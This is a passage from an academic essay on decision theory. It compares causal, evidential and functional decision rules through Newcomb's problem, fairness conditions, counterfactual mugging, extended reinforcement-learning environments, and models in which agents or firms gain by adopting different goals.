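Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, develops the causalist's case through a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, after they have played the game on television. Chloe separates the money the world gave each player from the money each player's choice added. Here is that accounting for a predictor that is 99% accurate:

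| | Average in front of the agent | Average taken | Average left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | \$991,000 | \$990,000 | \$1,000 |
| Two-boxer | \$11,000 | \$11,000 | \$0 |

The two-boxer takes every dollar available in every round, and the one-boxer always leaves \$1,000 behind. Chloe also describes a variant in which the predictor pays the contents of the closed box into the player's bank account the day before. The player can't check the account and only decides whether to pick up \$1,000. Erica agrees that the two games are alike in every relevant way, and says she would leave the \$1,000 in this one too. One-boxing looks odder in this variant than it did with a closed box on the table.

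Wells supports the reply with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the closed box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the closed box each month and usually gets \$1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets \$1,000. Blue is much richer, but only because of his eye color, and he forgoes \$1,000 a month by leaving the other box.

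Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and predicts one-boxing if the player's brain has a property, E, that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. He argues that one-boxers are rich because players with E usually get the chance to win a million, just as players with blue eyes do in Bluecomb. If he is right, their wealth comes from better opportunities and isn't evidence that they choose better.

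### Whether a prediction is like eye colour

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor punishes two-boxers, not rational agents. It doesn't care how an agent reaches its decision, so an agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. They accept that "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain why a rule known to be bad does well in an isolated case. But they think using this explanation against a new rule begs the question when people still disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational.

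A causalist can answer that the word "predictably" obscures the difficulty. When the agent chooses, it can still take one box, but it can no longer change what the predictor expected.

Ahmed distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like Bluecomb differently. Gallow gives Erica a view that he says agrees with Ahmed's, on which it is fair to compare two people's earnings only if they face the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Blue and Green know their own eye colours, so they have different evidence about the closed box, and comparing their earnings shows nothing. (Wells himself notes that an EDT agent that knew its eye colour would take both boxes in Bluecomb, because its choice would give it no new evidence about its eyes.) The two players in Newcomb's problem have the same evidence, so the comparison is fair.

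Weatherson doubts that EDT agents' higher earnings in Newcomb's problem show that EDT is the better rule. Wells described a two-stage problem in which EDT agents earn less than CDT agents. Ahmed replied in 2020 that the comparison was unfair because the two kinds of agent expect to act differently at the second stage. Weatherson points out that the agents' expectations also differ in Newcomb's problem. An agent that knows it follows CDT thinks the closed box is empty, and one that knows it follows EDT thinks it is full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, comparing earnings in Newcomb's problem is unfair too.

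This also complicates the opening description of two programs that differ only in their rule, because if they know their own rules, they will have different beliefs about the box. But changing the goal has the same effect, since the cardboard collector also expects an empty box.

A thought experiment shows the difference between Newcomb's problem and Bluecomb more clearly. An engineer builds many identical machines and tosses a coin to choose each one's decision rule before any predictor or observer looks at them. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxing machines earn \$979,000 more on average if the predictor is 99% accurate. The coin also determines which machines have property E, so E is part of how the rule produces the money. In Bluecomb, the coin has no effect on eye colour, so both groups have the same share of blue-eyed machines, and the one-boxing machines earn \$1,000 less.

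In the smoking lesion problem, the coin has no effect on who has the lesion, so machines whose rule lets them smoke get the pleasure of smoking without harming their health. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that the agent with the most utility on average would take one box and smoke. This result conflicts with the simple average that EDT agents use, because in the general population smokers get cancer more often than people who refrain.

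The experiment relies only on ordinary causation, so a causalist can accept its result. Even an engineer who follows CDT would install the one-boxing rule if she wanted her machines to get rich. But the causalist can still deny that a profitable rule must be rational. If a predictor paid a million dollars to any machine with a faulty adder, faulty adders would be profitable but still bad at arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that Newcomb's predictor is different because it pays for an act that any agent could perform, not for a faulty procedure.

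### Two comparisons among the same four numbers

The two sides agree about all the relevant amounts of money. Gallow brings this out by asking how each act would do in the circumstances that usually go with each choice. In the notation used earlier, with s for the hidden state of the closed box, the average for act b in the circumstances of an agent that chooses a is:

E(b | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(b, s)

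At 99% accuracy, this gives four numbers:

| | In a one-boxer's circumstances | In a two-boxer's circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one box would earn | \$990,000 | \$10,000 |
| Taking both boxes would earn | \$991,000 | \$11,000 |

Erica compares what each player earns in her own circumstances, \$990,000 against \$11,000. Chloe compares the two acts within each set of circumstances, and two-boxing earns \$1,000 more in both columns. Both have calculated correctly, but they disagree about which numbers to compare.

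Bales (2018), in *Richness and Rationality*, looks for a standard of fair comparison that doesn't assume either answer, and concludes that the argument from earnings can't settle the debate. He starts with a game in which black-haired people get \$1,000,000 for pressing a button marked "black", and blonde people get \$100 for pressing one marked "blonde". Anyone who presses the wrong button gets nothing. If 99% of each group press the right one, those who press "black" average \$990,000 and those who press "blonde" average \$99, even though the blonde people who pressed "blonde" did nothing wrong.

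Bales suggests that comparing people's earnings is a fair way to judge their choices only if their circumstances are alike except for the choice and whatever it makes a difference to. This condition explains the hair-colour game, and both sides can accept it, but they understand "makes a difference" differently. If it means causing something, the choice makes no difference to what is in the closed box, so the players' circumstances differ and the comparison is unfair, whereas if it means being evidence for something, the comparison is fair. The argument therefore counts against CDT only if one has already rejected the causal reading. Bales thinks it would be equally wrong to argue for CDT by assuming that reading.

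Lewis had reached a similar conclusion, which he called a standoff, by trying to reverse the problem so that EDT agents would be the ones who foreseeably stay poor. He imagined a predictor that announces it will leave a million only for agents it expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. But Lewis shows that there can be no such predictor. Suppose EDT counts taking one box as irrational. Given the announcement, taking one box is then very strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it after all. The same contradiction arises if EDT counts taking both boxes as irrational. If the two choices are tied, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million. Taking both boxes is then better by \$1,000, so the choices aren't tied.

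An EDT agent can therefore never be sure, when it chooses, that the predictor has richly rewarded the option it is about to reject. This follows from how EDT works. The agent picks whichever option goes with the highest average earnings, so in a single choice no other option can have a higher average by the agent's own estimates. Passing the earnings test in such a case is not independent evidence that EDT is a good rule.

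Erica uses two more games to show that the causalist's standard also has difficulties. In the first, the player opens one of two doors, black or white. The predictor has put \$100 behind the door it expects her not to open, and it is right 80% of the time. A player who opens the black door averages \$20, but the white door would have earned her \$80 in the same circumstances. The reverse is true if she opens the white door. If acts are compared within one set of circumstances, both choices are therefore wrong. Chloe eventually proposes that a player should waste as little as possible compared with the alternative. Both doors waste \$60, so either is acceptable, and two-boxing still wastes less than one-boxing.

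The second game has two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains \$20. Envelope X contains \$100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y and nothing otherwise, and the predictor is 90% accurate. A player who takes X averages \$10 when she could have had \$20, so she wastes \$10. A player who takes Y gets \$20 when X would have averaged \$90, so she wastes \$70. On Chloe's proposal, the rational player takes X and makes half as much money as Erica on average.

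Chloe accepts this result because she thinks a rational choice is one that creates wealth, regardless of who ends up with more. Other causalists need not agree with her. Weatherson describes four causalist positions on choices where the better act depends on what the predictor expected, and says that CDT now names a family of theories.

### How far this restores the parallel

If success means average earnings, the CDT agent is less successful than the one-boxer at a goal they share, and the difference between rules and goals remains. If success means doing as well as possible given what the agent can't affect, the CDT agent always succeeds in Newcomb's problem. The EDT agent also always succeeds if its choice is judged by everything it is evidence of. Under these last two definitions of success, rules begin to resemble goals, because each rule supplies a standard that its own choices meet.

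The resemblance is only partial, because the two agents still want the same thing. Wells says that the two-boxer envies the one-boxer for being the kind of person the predictor favours, but doesn't wish to choose as the one-boxer does. The cardboard collector has no reason to envy anyone. Changing an agent's rule, unlike changing its goal, doesn't affect which outcomes count as good, only how much credit the agent gets for them. Before the game, the CDT and EDT agents could agree on who was likely to leave richer, and both would call that the better outcome.

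The CDT agent has no obvious defect on Bostrom's definition of intelligence. It forecasts as well as the one-boxer and knows all four numbers in the table. It is worse at means-ends reasoning only if Erica's comparison is the right one, and no neutral argument has shown that it is. Armstrong's definition is based on results, and the CDT agent looks worse on it because the CDT machines in the engineer's experiment earn far less.

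But Armstrong asks about general situations, and earnings in one problem can be a very poor guide to earnings in general. A version of the minimising machine could use CDT's probabilities and always pick the act with the lowest expected earnings. In Newcomb's problem, it calculates that taking one box always earns \$1,000 less than taking both, so it takes one. The predictor usually foresees this and fills the box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the machine averages \$990,000, as much as the EDT agent and ninety times as much as the CDT agent, even though it aims to earn as little as possible.

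## Environments built to reward or punish a particular rule

The minimising machine matches an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem and fails almost everywhere else. How well a rule performs therefore depends on the environment, and for every rule one can describe an environment in which it does worse than all the others.

### No rule does best everywhere

For any decision rule D, one can imagine an inspector that can tell which rule an agent follows. It gives a reward of 1 to every agent that doesn't follow D and 0 to every agent that does, whatever they choose. So no rule does at least as well as its rivals in every environment. An inspector that rewards only the followers of D would instead make D the best rule to have in that environment, however foolish it is.

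Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a rule they call "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most problems, but it does well if a reliable predictor rewards agents that follow it and punishes all others.

The table compares this rule with CDT and EDT in three environments. In the first, the agent chooses between box A, which is empty, and box B, which holds a prize worth 1. In the other two, an inspector pays the agent according to which rule the agent uses.

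| Rule | Box A or box B | Inspector pays all but EDT agents | Inspector pays only alphabetical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EDT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alphabetical | 0 | 1 | 1 |

CDT and the alphabetical rule both total 2, and EDT totals 1. The tie doesn't show that the alphabetical rule is as good as CDT, because most real choices are more like the two boxes than like the inspectors.

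An environment can also be built to punish a particular goal. An inspector could wash away the sand whenever the machine on the beach wants to count it, and leave the sand alone for every other machine. Sand counters would then always fail, but this wouldn't show that an intelligent agent can't have the goal of counting sand. In the same way, a rule's failure before a hostile inspector doesn't show that an intelligent agent can't follow that rule. So the fact that every rule fails somewhere doesn't refute the parallel thesis.

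### The fairness condition

A causalist can claim that Newcomb's predictor is just another inspector, one that rewards EDT and FDT agents. The usual reply is that only fair problems should count. A problem is fair if its payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do, and not on which rule produces that behaviour. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense. If the options are labelled "one box" and "two boxes", an alphabetical agent takes one box and gets the million as reliably as an EDT agent does. The inspectors are unfair, because a CDT agent that made the same choices as an alphabetical agent would still get nothing from the inspector in the last column.

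Yudkowsky and Soares also require that the agent's beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. A mind reader who pays a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem is unfair by this standard, because the payment depends on behaviour in a different problem. They think FDT does better than CDT and EDT across fair problems, and report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. But they admit that nobody has yet defined fairness precisely.

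Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe one obstacle, a game in which a copy of an FDT agent picks left or right in another room and the player wins only by picking the other side. The game looks fair because the payoff depends only on which sides they pick. But an FDT player always picks the same side as the copy and loses, while a CDT or EDT player might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unfair to the FDT player, and that we should compare its result with that of a CDT player facing a copy of a CDT agent. They know of no general way to translate a problem that is unfair to one rule into a matching problem that is unfair to another. One can also set up this game against any rule that never randomises, so the construction showing that no rule is best still works without an inspector.

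Causalists may also want a stricter condition, under which payoffs can depend only on what the agent does, not on what anyone expects it to do. Newcomb's problem would then be unfair, and no rule would beat CDT in the remaining problems. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the looser condition by arguing that an agent controls which act it chooses, even if it doesn't control which procedure it runs. Causalists reply, as they do about Newcomb's problem, that the prediction is already fixed. Each condition favours the rule its supporters already preferred, so an appeal to fairness can't settle which rule is better.

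Armstrong's test of success across general situations does not mention fairness, so some of those situations could be unfair. If a government licensed only planning programs that used an approved decision rule, programs with other rules would achieve less, however well they chose. Excluding such cases makes sense when judging which rule chooses best, but less sense when predicting which agents will be effective.

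### Counterfactual mugging

People who agree that a problem is fair can still disagree about which rule does better in it. Counterfactual mugging is an example. It counts as fair because its payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do in the problem. In the table, the "unlucky" side of the coin is the one on which the predictor asks for money, and the "lucky" side is the one on which it rewards agents that would have paid.

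| Policy | Coin lands on lucky side | Coin lands on unlucky side | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | \$10,000 | −\$100 | \$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 |

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an agent that has seen the coin land on the unlucky side can only lose by paying. Nesov had the agent learn about the game only after the coin had landed, so that it could not have committed itself earlier. He asked whether giving up \$100 for a benefit that exists only in a counterfactual situation is "an example of winning".

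Muehlhauser and crazy88 find refusing to pay intuitively right, but they also give an argument for paying. Agents that pay do better on average than agents that refuse, and a rational agent can still lose in a particular case, as when it loses a good bet. The comparison is imperfect because a bettor agrees to the risk beforehand, and this agent never had the chance to.

The argument from earnings is also less clear here than in Newcomb's problem. Among all the agents the predictor might have dealt with, those that pay are richer on average, but among the agents it asked for money, those that refuse are always richer. An engineer who had to choose a rule for her machines before the toss would make them pay. But a machine that is asked for money has already lost the toss, so the average may give it no reason to pay.

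Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case with higher stakes, in which a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent \$1,000,000, unless the agent sends her \$1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once the letter arrives, because \$1,000 is less than \$1,000,000, so she blackmails them. FDT agents refuse, so a perfect predictor never blackmails them. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents that would refuse, refusing costs \$900 on average and paying costs \$1,000, so an FDT agent still refuses. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

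Most of the agents in that \$900 average never get a letter. An FDT agent that does get one refuses to pay and loses the full million, although it knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls the theory's advice "insane" in cases such as blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the advice is odd, and that enough such oddness might justify predicting that FDT will fail some fair test nobody has thought of yet.

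These cases add a difficulty that has no obvious counterpart for goals. The goal determines how good each outcome is, but not whether an agent should still count outcomes it now knows will not happen. A CDT agent ignores them and a UDT agent includes them, so each does best when outcomes are averaged its own way.

The advantage of paying also depends on which other predictors exist. In LessWrong's *counterfactual mugging* discussion, a commenter imagines a second predictor called No-mega, which pays \$10,000 to agents that would have refused the request for \$100 and nothing to those that would have paid. The commenter then imagines a box that releases No-mega with probability p, and otherwise releases the original predictor, which tosses its coin as before. Before the box opens, the two policies have these expected values:

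Pay when asked: (1 − p) × \$4,950

Refuse when asked: p × \$10,000

Paying is better if p is below about 33%, and refusing is better if p is higher. When both predictors come out of the same box, the agent's answer to the request is part of the problem. This answers the possible objection that No-mega is unfair because it rewards behaviour in a different problem. Whether a problem is fair can therefore depend on where we decide it begins and ends.

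### How often the rules come apart

If problems like these almost never arise, a highly capable agent could follow any of the rules and lose little. Bostrom makes a similar point about beliefs. If an agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, a clever bookmaker could exploit it with a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look good to the agent but together guarantee a loss. But Bostrom notes that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, doesn't stand to lose much from some incoherence. It may even gain by saving the effort of making all its beliefs consistent. He concludes that we have no general reason to expect agents to seek improvements in their thinking that wouldn't help them achieve their goals.

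A CDT agent that rarely meets a predictor is in a similar position, though its loss depends on the stakes as well as on how often the problem comes up. If one decision in a million were a Newcomb problem with the usual prizes and a predictor that is 99% accurate, two-boxing would cost the agent an average of 98 cents per decision. That loss is trivial if the agent's typical decision involves thousands of dollars, but serious if it involves a few cents.

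Other remarks in Bostrom's paper suggest that predictors and copies may matter more to artificial agents than to people. He notes that software agents can easily copy themselves exactly, and one copy is enough for a twin prisoner's dilemma. He also notes that the standard models in which information never harms an agent assume that other agents can't see its internal workings, and he lists this among the assumptions that often fail in the real world.

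Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) go further in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* and claim that such situations are commonplace when AI systems interact with other agents. Their main example is a self-driving car. Suppose engineers test it by choosing careful or aggressive driving at random each day. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, and careful driving turns out to be worth the extra time because it prevents accidents. But if many careful self-driving cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut in front of them. Careful driving then takes longer and loses some of its safety benefit. Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers have bullied timid self-driving cars.

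The car example alone does not show a difference between the decision rules. If a car's behaviour today affects how people treat it tomorrow, a CDT agent will take that into account. A CDT engineer choosing one policy for a whole fleet will also consider how other drivers will respond to it. The rules recommend different actions when each car decides for itself and cares only about its own journeys.

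Suppose 100,000 cars run the same program. Giving way at a junction saves a car 1 unit of expected accident costs. But if all the cars give way, other drivers exploit them, and each car loses 3 units per junction. One car's choice contributes only 0.00003 units of that loss, so a CDT car gives way. So do all the others, and each ends up 2 units worse off than if none had given way. An FDT car treats the choices of all 100,000 as the output of one procedure, so it compares losing 2 units with losing none and doesn't give way.

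Bell and colleagues add that most real situations are only partly like Newcomb's problem, since most of what happens around a car responds to its acts and not to its policy. Neither they nor Bostrom count how often the rules disagree in practice. The examples show that the rules can disagree without science-fiction predictors, but not how much an agent's success depends on which rule it follows.

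Even where such situations are common, experience may not teach an agent to handle them well. Bell and colleagues studied programs that learn by trial and error, estimating the average reward for each act and increasingly choosing the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability q that the agent will take only the closed box, and fills that box with probability q. The closed box is worth 10 when full, and the open box is worth 5. An agent's average reward is then 5 + 5q, so the best policy is always to take only the closed box, which earns 10. But at any fixed q, taking both boxes earns 5 more on average than taking only the closed box, and the estimates of a program that keeps trying both acts will come to reflect this. If the program settles on a policy at all, it settles on always taking both boxes, which earns 5. A program can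 therefore learn effectively from rewards and still end up choosing as a CDT agent would.

### Weighting the environments

The Legg-Hutter measure assigns a weight to each environment, which gives a mathematical form to the question of how common such environments are. But the environments in the original measure respond only to the agent's actions, so they contain no predictors that inspect the agent itself.

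In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) remove this restriction. Their "extended environments" can also simulate the agent to determine what it would do in situations that never arise. The new measure keeps the Legg-Hutter formula but also covers those extended environments in which every agent's total reward lies between −1 and 1.

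In one of their examples, the agent sees a button on 25% of turns. It gets +1 for pushing the button and −1 for not pushing it. On the other 75% of turns there is no button, and nothing the agent does matters. The environment instead simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and gives it −1 if it would push and +1 if it wouldn't. Pushing a real button has no bad consequences, then or later, so a CDT agent that understands the environment pushes every time. A UDT agent chooses a whole policy and never pushes. If w is the share of turns without a button, their average rewards per turn are:

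Always push: (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w

Never push: w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

At w = 75%, always pushing averages −0.5 and never pushing averages +0.5. At w = 25%, the two averages swap. The CDT agent does better than the UDT agent when fewer than half of the turns depend on a simulation, and worse when more than half do. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 turns of the 75% version. All four did poorly, averaging between −0.24 and −0.50 per turn.

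The extended measure includes a partial fairness condition. Alexander and colleagues require an environment to treat two programs alike if they would respond identically to every possible history, even if their code differs. This excludes an inspector that rewards agents for their code alone. But an environment can still give a simulated agent an imaginary Newcomb problem and then reward or punish the real agent for the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, because the answer belongs to a different problem. So wherever two rules would choose differently, each has some extended environment that rewards it at the other's expense.

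Alexander and colleagues describe two agents that always take the same act, a, in practice. The agents differ only in what they would do after a history in which they had taken another act, b. One would then take a, and the other would take b. An extended environment simulates this impossible situation and gives a reward of 1 to the agent that would take a and 0 to the other. The original measure gives both agents the same score because they behave identically in every ordinary environment. Alexander and colleagues prove that the extended measure can give them different scores if it puts nearly all its weight on this one environment. They regard such a weighting as unreasonable, but the formula does not determine which weightings are reasonable.

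The measure is also not neutral in the dispute about earnings, because it counts what each agent actually receives. As a result, one-boxing is clearly the best strategy when Newcomb's problem is written as an extended environment, as Alexander and colleagues note. A causalist who thinks one-boxers are rich only because they had better opportunities will not accept the measure as a test of how well an agent chooses.

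Still, the measure limits how much the choice of rule can affect the score. Suppose two rules lead to the same acts in every environment that doesn't read the agent, as CDT, EDT and FDT do in AIXI's framework. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and let w now stand for the total weight on environments that do read the agent. Since every total reward lies between −1 and 1, the two scores can differ by at most 2w. If w is 1%, the gap is at most 0.02. Two agents with equally good forecasts and plans then get nearly the same score whichever of the two rules they follow, so the restricted parallel thesis is safe on this measure.

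It is less safe if w is large, and preferring simple environments doesn't guarantee that w is small, because an extended environment receives the agent as an input and may need only a few extra lines of code to simulate the agent. At w = 50%, the gap could be as large as 1, which is the difference between a perfect score and the score of an agent that earns nothing on average.

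## When adopting a different goal makes an agent more successful

An agent's goal sets the standard for its success, but it can also affect how close the agent comes to meeting that standard. If other agents can see what it wants, they may treat it differently, so it can sometimes achieve more of its original goal by adopting another one.

### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom expects most agents to protect their final goals from change, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps pursuing it. But he lists situations in which an agent might change its final goal on purpose.

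The most important case involves trust. An agent may miss out on good deals if potential partners doubt that it will keep its promises. Bostrom suggests that it could adopt a final goal of honouring its earlier commitments and let others verify that it has this goal.

Suppose a neighbour offers to carry the sand-counting machine to a sheltered beach, where it could count 1,000 grains in any weather instead of an expected 900. In return, the machine must later do a job that uses enough battery to count 40 grains. Once it is on the sheltered beach, doing the job would only reduce its count, so a CDT machine that cares only about sand would break its promise. A neighbour who foresees this won't carry it. If the neighbour can see that the machine has come to care about keeping promises as well, the machine gets the lift, does the job and counts 960 grains, which is 60 more than it could otherwise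 expect.

Other agents may also simply prefer that an agent have a particular goal. A rich lover of mathematics might offer a machine that wants to count sand a deal: if it agrees to care only about pi, he will pay for ten more machines to count sand. Those ten would count far more sand than the original machine would have counted alone. This patron rewards the agent for its goal rather than its choices, much as the inspectors reward agents for their decision rule.

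Bostrom's remaining exceptions don't depend on how others react. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. It may also delete part of its utility function to free up storage space. If that part matters in one situation in a million, and makes a difference of 1,000 units there, keeping it is worth 0.001 units on average. If storing it takes resources worth 0.01 units, the agent would do better to delete it.

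Bostrom's human example is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, although they may not like children yet. He suggests that this person might already want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or might want the experience of being a parent, which may require the change in values.

An agent that uses EDT may also change its goal because the change would give it evidence about similar agents. In Bostrom's example, the agent becomes altruistic towards similar agents elsewhere. Bostrom adds that the agent could get an equivalent result without changing its goal, by choosing at each moment to act as if it were altruistic. The results could differ if the agent later learned what the others had done. Its own acts would then give it no new evidence about them, so an agent that was only acting as if it were altruistic would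 have no reason to continue.

### A firm that gains by valuing output

Economists have modelled such gains for competing firms. John Vickers introduced the standard model in 1985 in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, which begins by observing that a person may prefer the results of letting an agent with different preferences make their decisions. In his simplest example, a monopolist faces a possible competitor. Once the competitor has entered the market, fighting it costs the monopolist more than accommodating it. But if the monopolist's managers are known to enjoy fighting, the competitor stays out and the monopolist doesn't have to fight.

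*Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude* (Lambertini and Trombetta, 1998) restates Vickers's main model, in which two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 − Q, where Q is total output. If one firm produces x and the other y, the first earns x(12 − x − y). Its most profitable output is (12 − y)/2, and its rival's is (12 − x)/2. If both firms maximise profit, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

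Now the first owner hires a manager who values output at 3 per unit in addition to profit. This manager maximises x(12 − x − y) + 3x, and so chooses x = (15 − y)/2. The rival knows this and expects the first firm to produce more, so it cuts its own output to keep the price from falling too far. The first firm ends up producing 6 and the rival 3. The price falls to 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. The first owner, who cares only about profit, has gained 2 by hiring a manager who also values output.

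The rival's owner can do the same. If each owner maximizes profit by choosing how much their manager values output, given the other owner's choice, both choose 2.4 per unit. Each firm then produces 4.8 units and earns 11.52. The table lists the first firm's profit first.

| | Rival's manager wants only profit | Rival's manager also values output |
|---|---|---|
| First firm's manager wants only profit | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
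| First firm's manager also values output | 18, 9 | 11.52, 11.52 |

Lambertini and Trombetta point out that this is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other owner does, each does better by hiring a manager who values output as well as profit, but both would be better off if neither did.

The gain depends on the rival knowing about the manager. If the first owner hired the same manager in secret, the rival would keep producing 4. The manager would then produce 5.5, the price would fall to 2.5, and the firm would earn 13.75, less than if its manager had wanted only profit.

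Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, reach a similar result for managers who care about a mixture of profit and sales revenue. (The example above uses output instead of revenue because it has no production costs, which makes revenue and profit the same.) They assume that managers know each other's contracts, and argue that each owner would want the contracts to be known. They also show that the most useful goal depends on the kind of competition. If firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, each owner wants a manager who cares less about sales. Such a manager charges more, which encourages the rival to charge more too, and both firms earn higher profits. With a very large number of firms, or only one, owners do best with managers who maximise profit.

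Bloomfield found some evidence of this behaviour in executives' pay. Firms tie pay to revenue more often when they have more to gain from committing to aggressive competition, but only when they credibly disclose that pay. Rivals also seem to adjust production in response to disclosed contracts, but Bloomfield found no similar evidence for undisclosed ones.

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) study games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as how much to produce, and can see each other's goals. They prove that in almost every such game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal, some amount of distortion leaves the player better off by its original goal, as long as the other player's goal is undistorted.

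The two firms show why. If the first firm's manager values output at θ per unit, its profit is:

Rival knows: 16 + 4θ/3 − 2θ²/9

Rival doesn't know: 16 − θ²/4

The second formula gives the cost of departing from maximum profit. This cost is tiny for a small θ because it depends on the square of θ. At θ = 0.1, the cost is 0.0025, but the rival's reaction more than offsets it, for an overall gain of about 0.13. A small negative θ would lower profit, so the distortion has to be in the right direction.

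Heifetz and colleagues also consider populations in which more successful types spread, and show that these populations do not converge on agents that maximise their actual payoffs. In one example, this remains true when players see each other's preferences imperfectly. But *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes how more complicated strategies can displace distorted goals. If a population behaves inefficiently, newcomers can imitate its members when they meet them and act efficiently when they meet each other. Distorted goals might still survive if such strategies are harder to learn and carry out.

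A firm could also earn 18 by changing its decision rule instead of its goal. Suppose its rival can predict its output, x, and responds with the most profitable output, (12 − x)/2. The firm's profit is then x(12 − x)/2, which is highest at x = 6. A firm that wants only profit will produce 6 if its decision rule takes the rival's prediction into account. A CDT firm won't, because it treats the rival's output as fixed. If the rival produces 3, the CDT firm calculates that it could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5. But a rival that expected this would not produce 3. The firm that produces 6 passes up an apparent gain of 2.25, much as a one-boxer passes up \$1,000.

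### Emotions as commitments

The economist Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, applies a similar idea to people. A blush can embarrass someone by exposing a lie, but people known to blush have an advantage in situations that require trust. Frank models how tastes might develop because they help people commit to acts that will later look unattractive.

An article in Prospect illustrates the problem with a story from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper wants to release his victim but fears she will go to the police. She promises not to, but he doesn't believe her, since she would lose nothing by breaking the promise once she was free. Schelling suggests that she confess to a terrible crime so that the kidnapper could give evidence against her too, but most victims have no such crime to confess. A visible and sincere desire to keep her word would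 also solve the problem. She could adopt this desire purely to survive, but it would work only if she still had it after her release.

*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins 2012) summarises the fuller theory in Frank's later book. Guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger leads them to punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. Others can often see that someone has these emotions, so they trade with the honest person and avoid provoking the angry one.

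Suppose two different people face the payoffs from the twin prisoner's dilemma, and guilt makes defecting against a cooperator feel 3 units worse. Defecting then feels worth 2 instead of 5, while cooperating is worth 3, so each person prefers to cooperate if the other does. If they can recognise this in each other, they can both cooperate and get 3 instead of 1, without either feeling guilty. But a person who cooperates gets nothing if the other only pretends to feel guilt and defects.

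Frank's answer to this danger is that emotions are hard to fake. Collins has doubts, because many psychopaths seem trustworthy, and he thinks concern for reputation may sometimes have the same effect as guilt. Frank's theory allows for some cheats. If everyone is honest, people stop checking and cheats do well, but if nearly everyone cheats, the few honest people gain by seeking each other out.

*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) argues that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, each player wants to cooperate if the other will. The two guilty people are playing a prisoner's dilemma if we count only their original payoffs, but an assurance game if we also count their guilt.

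It is also unclear whether guilt changes a person's final goal. It does if the person comes to value honesty for its own sake. If they only want to avoid feeling bad, they have the same goal as before and a new reason to expect cheating to hurt. If guilt stops them from acting on their calculations at all, it is more like a change of decision rule.

### Goals that are easy to satisfy

An agent that adopts an easier goal may also seem more successful while doing worse by its original goal. Suppose the machine on the beach swaps its goal of counting sand for that of computing one digit of pi, which it can do every day in any weather before switching itself off. It now fully achieves its goal, whereas before it had a 10% chance of counting nothing. But it no longer counts any sand, so it does much worse by its original goal.

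The two results also have no common scale. A utility function's numbers matter only for comparing one agent's options, so adding 1,000 to every outcome changes none of its choices. An agent whose utility is 1,000 is not necessarily more successful than one whose utility is 900. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can never fail, however badly it plans.

One way to allow for a goal's difficulty is to compare the agent's result with the best possible result and with the result of acting at random:

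score = (result − random result) / (best result − random result)

When the machines have their usual options of counting sand all day, computing pi all day or splitting the day, the maximising machine scores 1, the machine that acts at random scores 0 and the minimising machine scores −1, whichever of the two goals they have. Changing a machine's goal therefore doesn't change its score, but changing its decision rule does. The formula gives no score to an indifferent agent, because its best and random results are the same.

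Goals that sound easy can also keep an agent very busy. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less expected utility than the last, but the agent will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks if nothing else it could do has a higher expected utility.

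Adopting a preference that is easier to satisfy sometimes helps an agent. AIER's *What preferences do you want?* argues that a poor person should want to like cheap things. People who prefer carbonated wine coolers to fine wine get more satisfaction from a cheaper drink. If they ultimately want enjoyment, a taste for cheap drinks helps them get it without changing their final goal. But someone who valued fine wine for its own sake would lose something by ceasing to care about it, however pleased they were afterwards.

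### What changes with a goal and what changes with a rule

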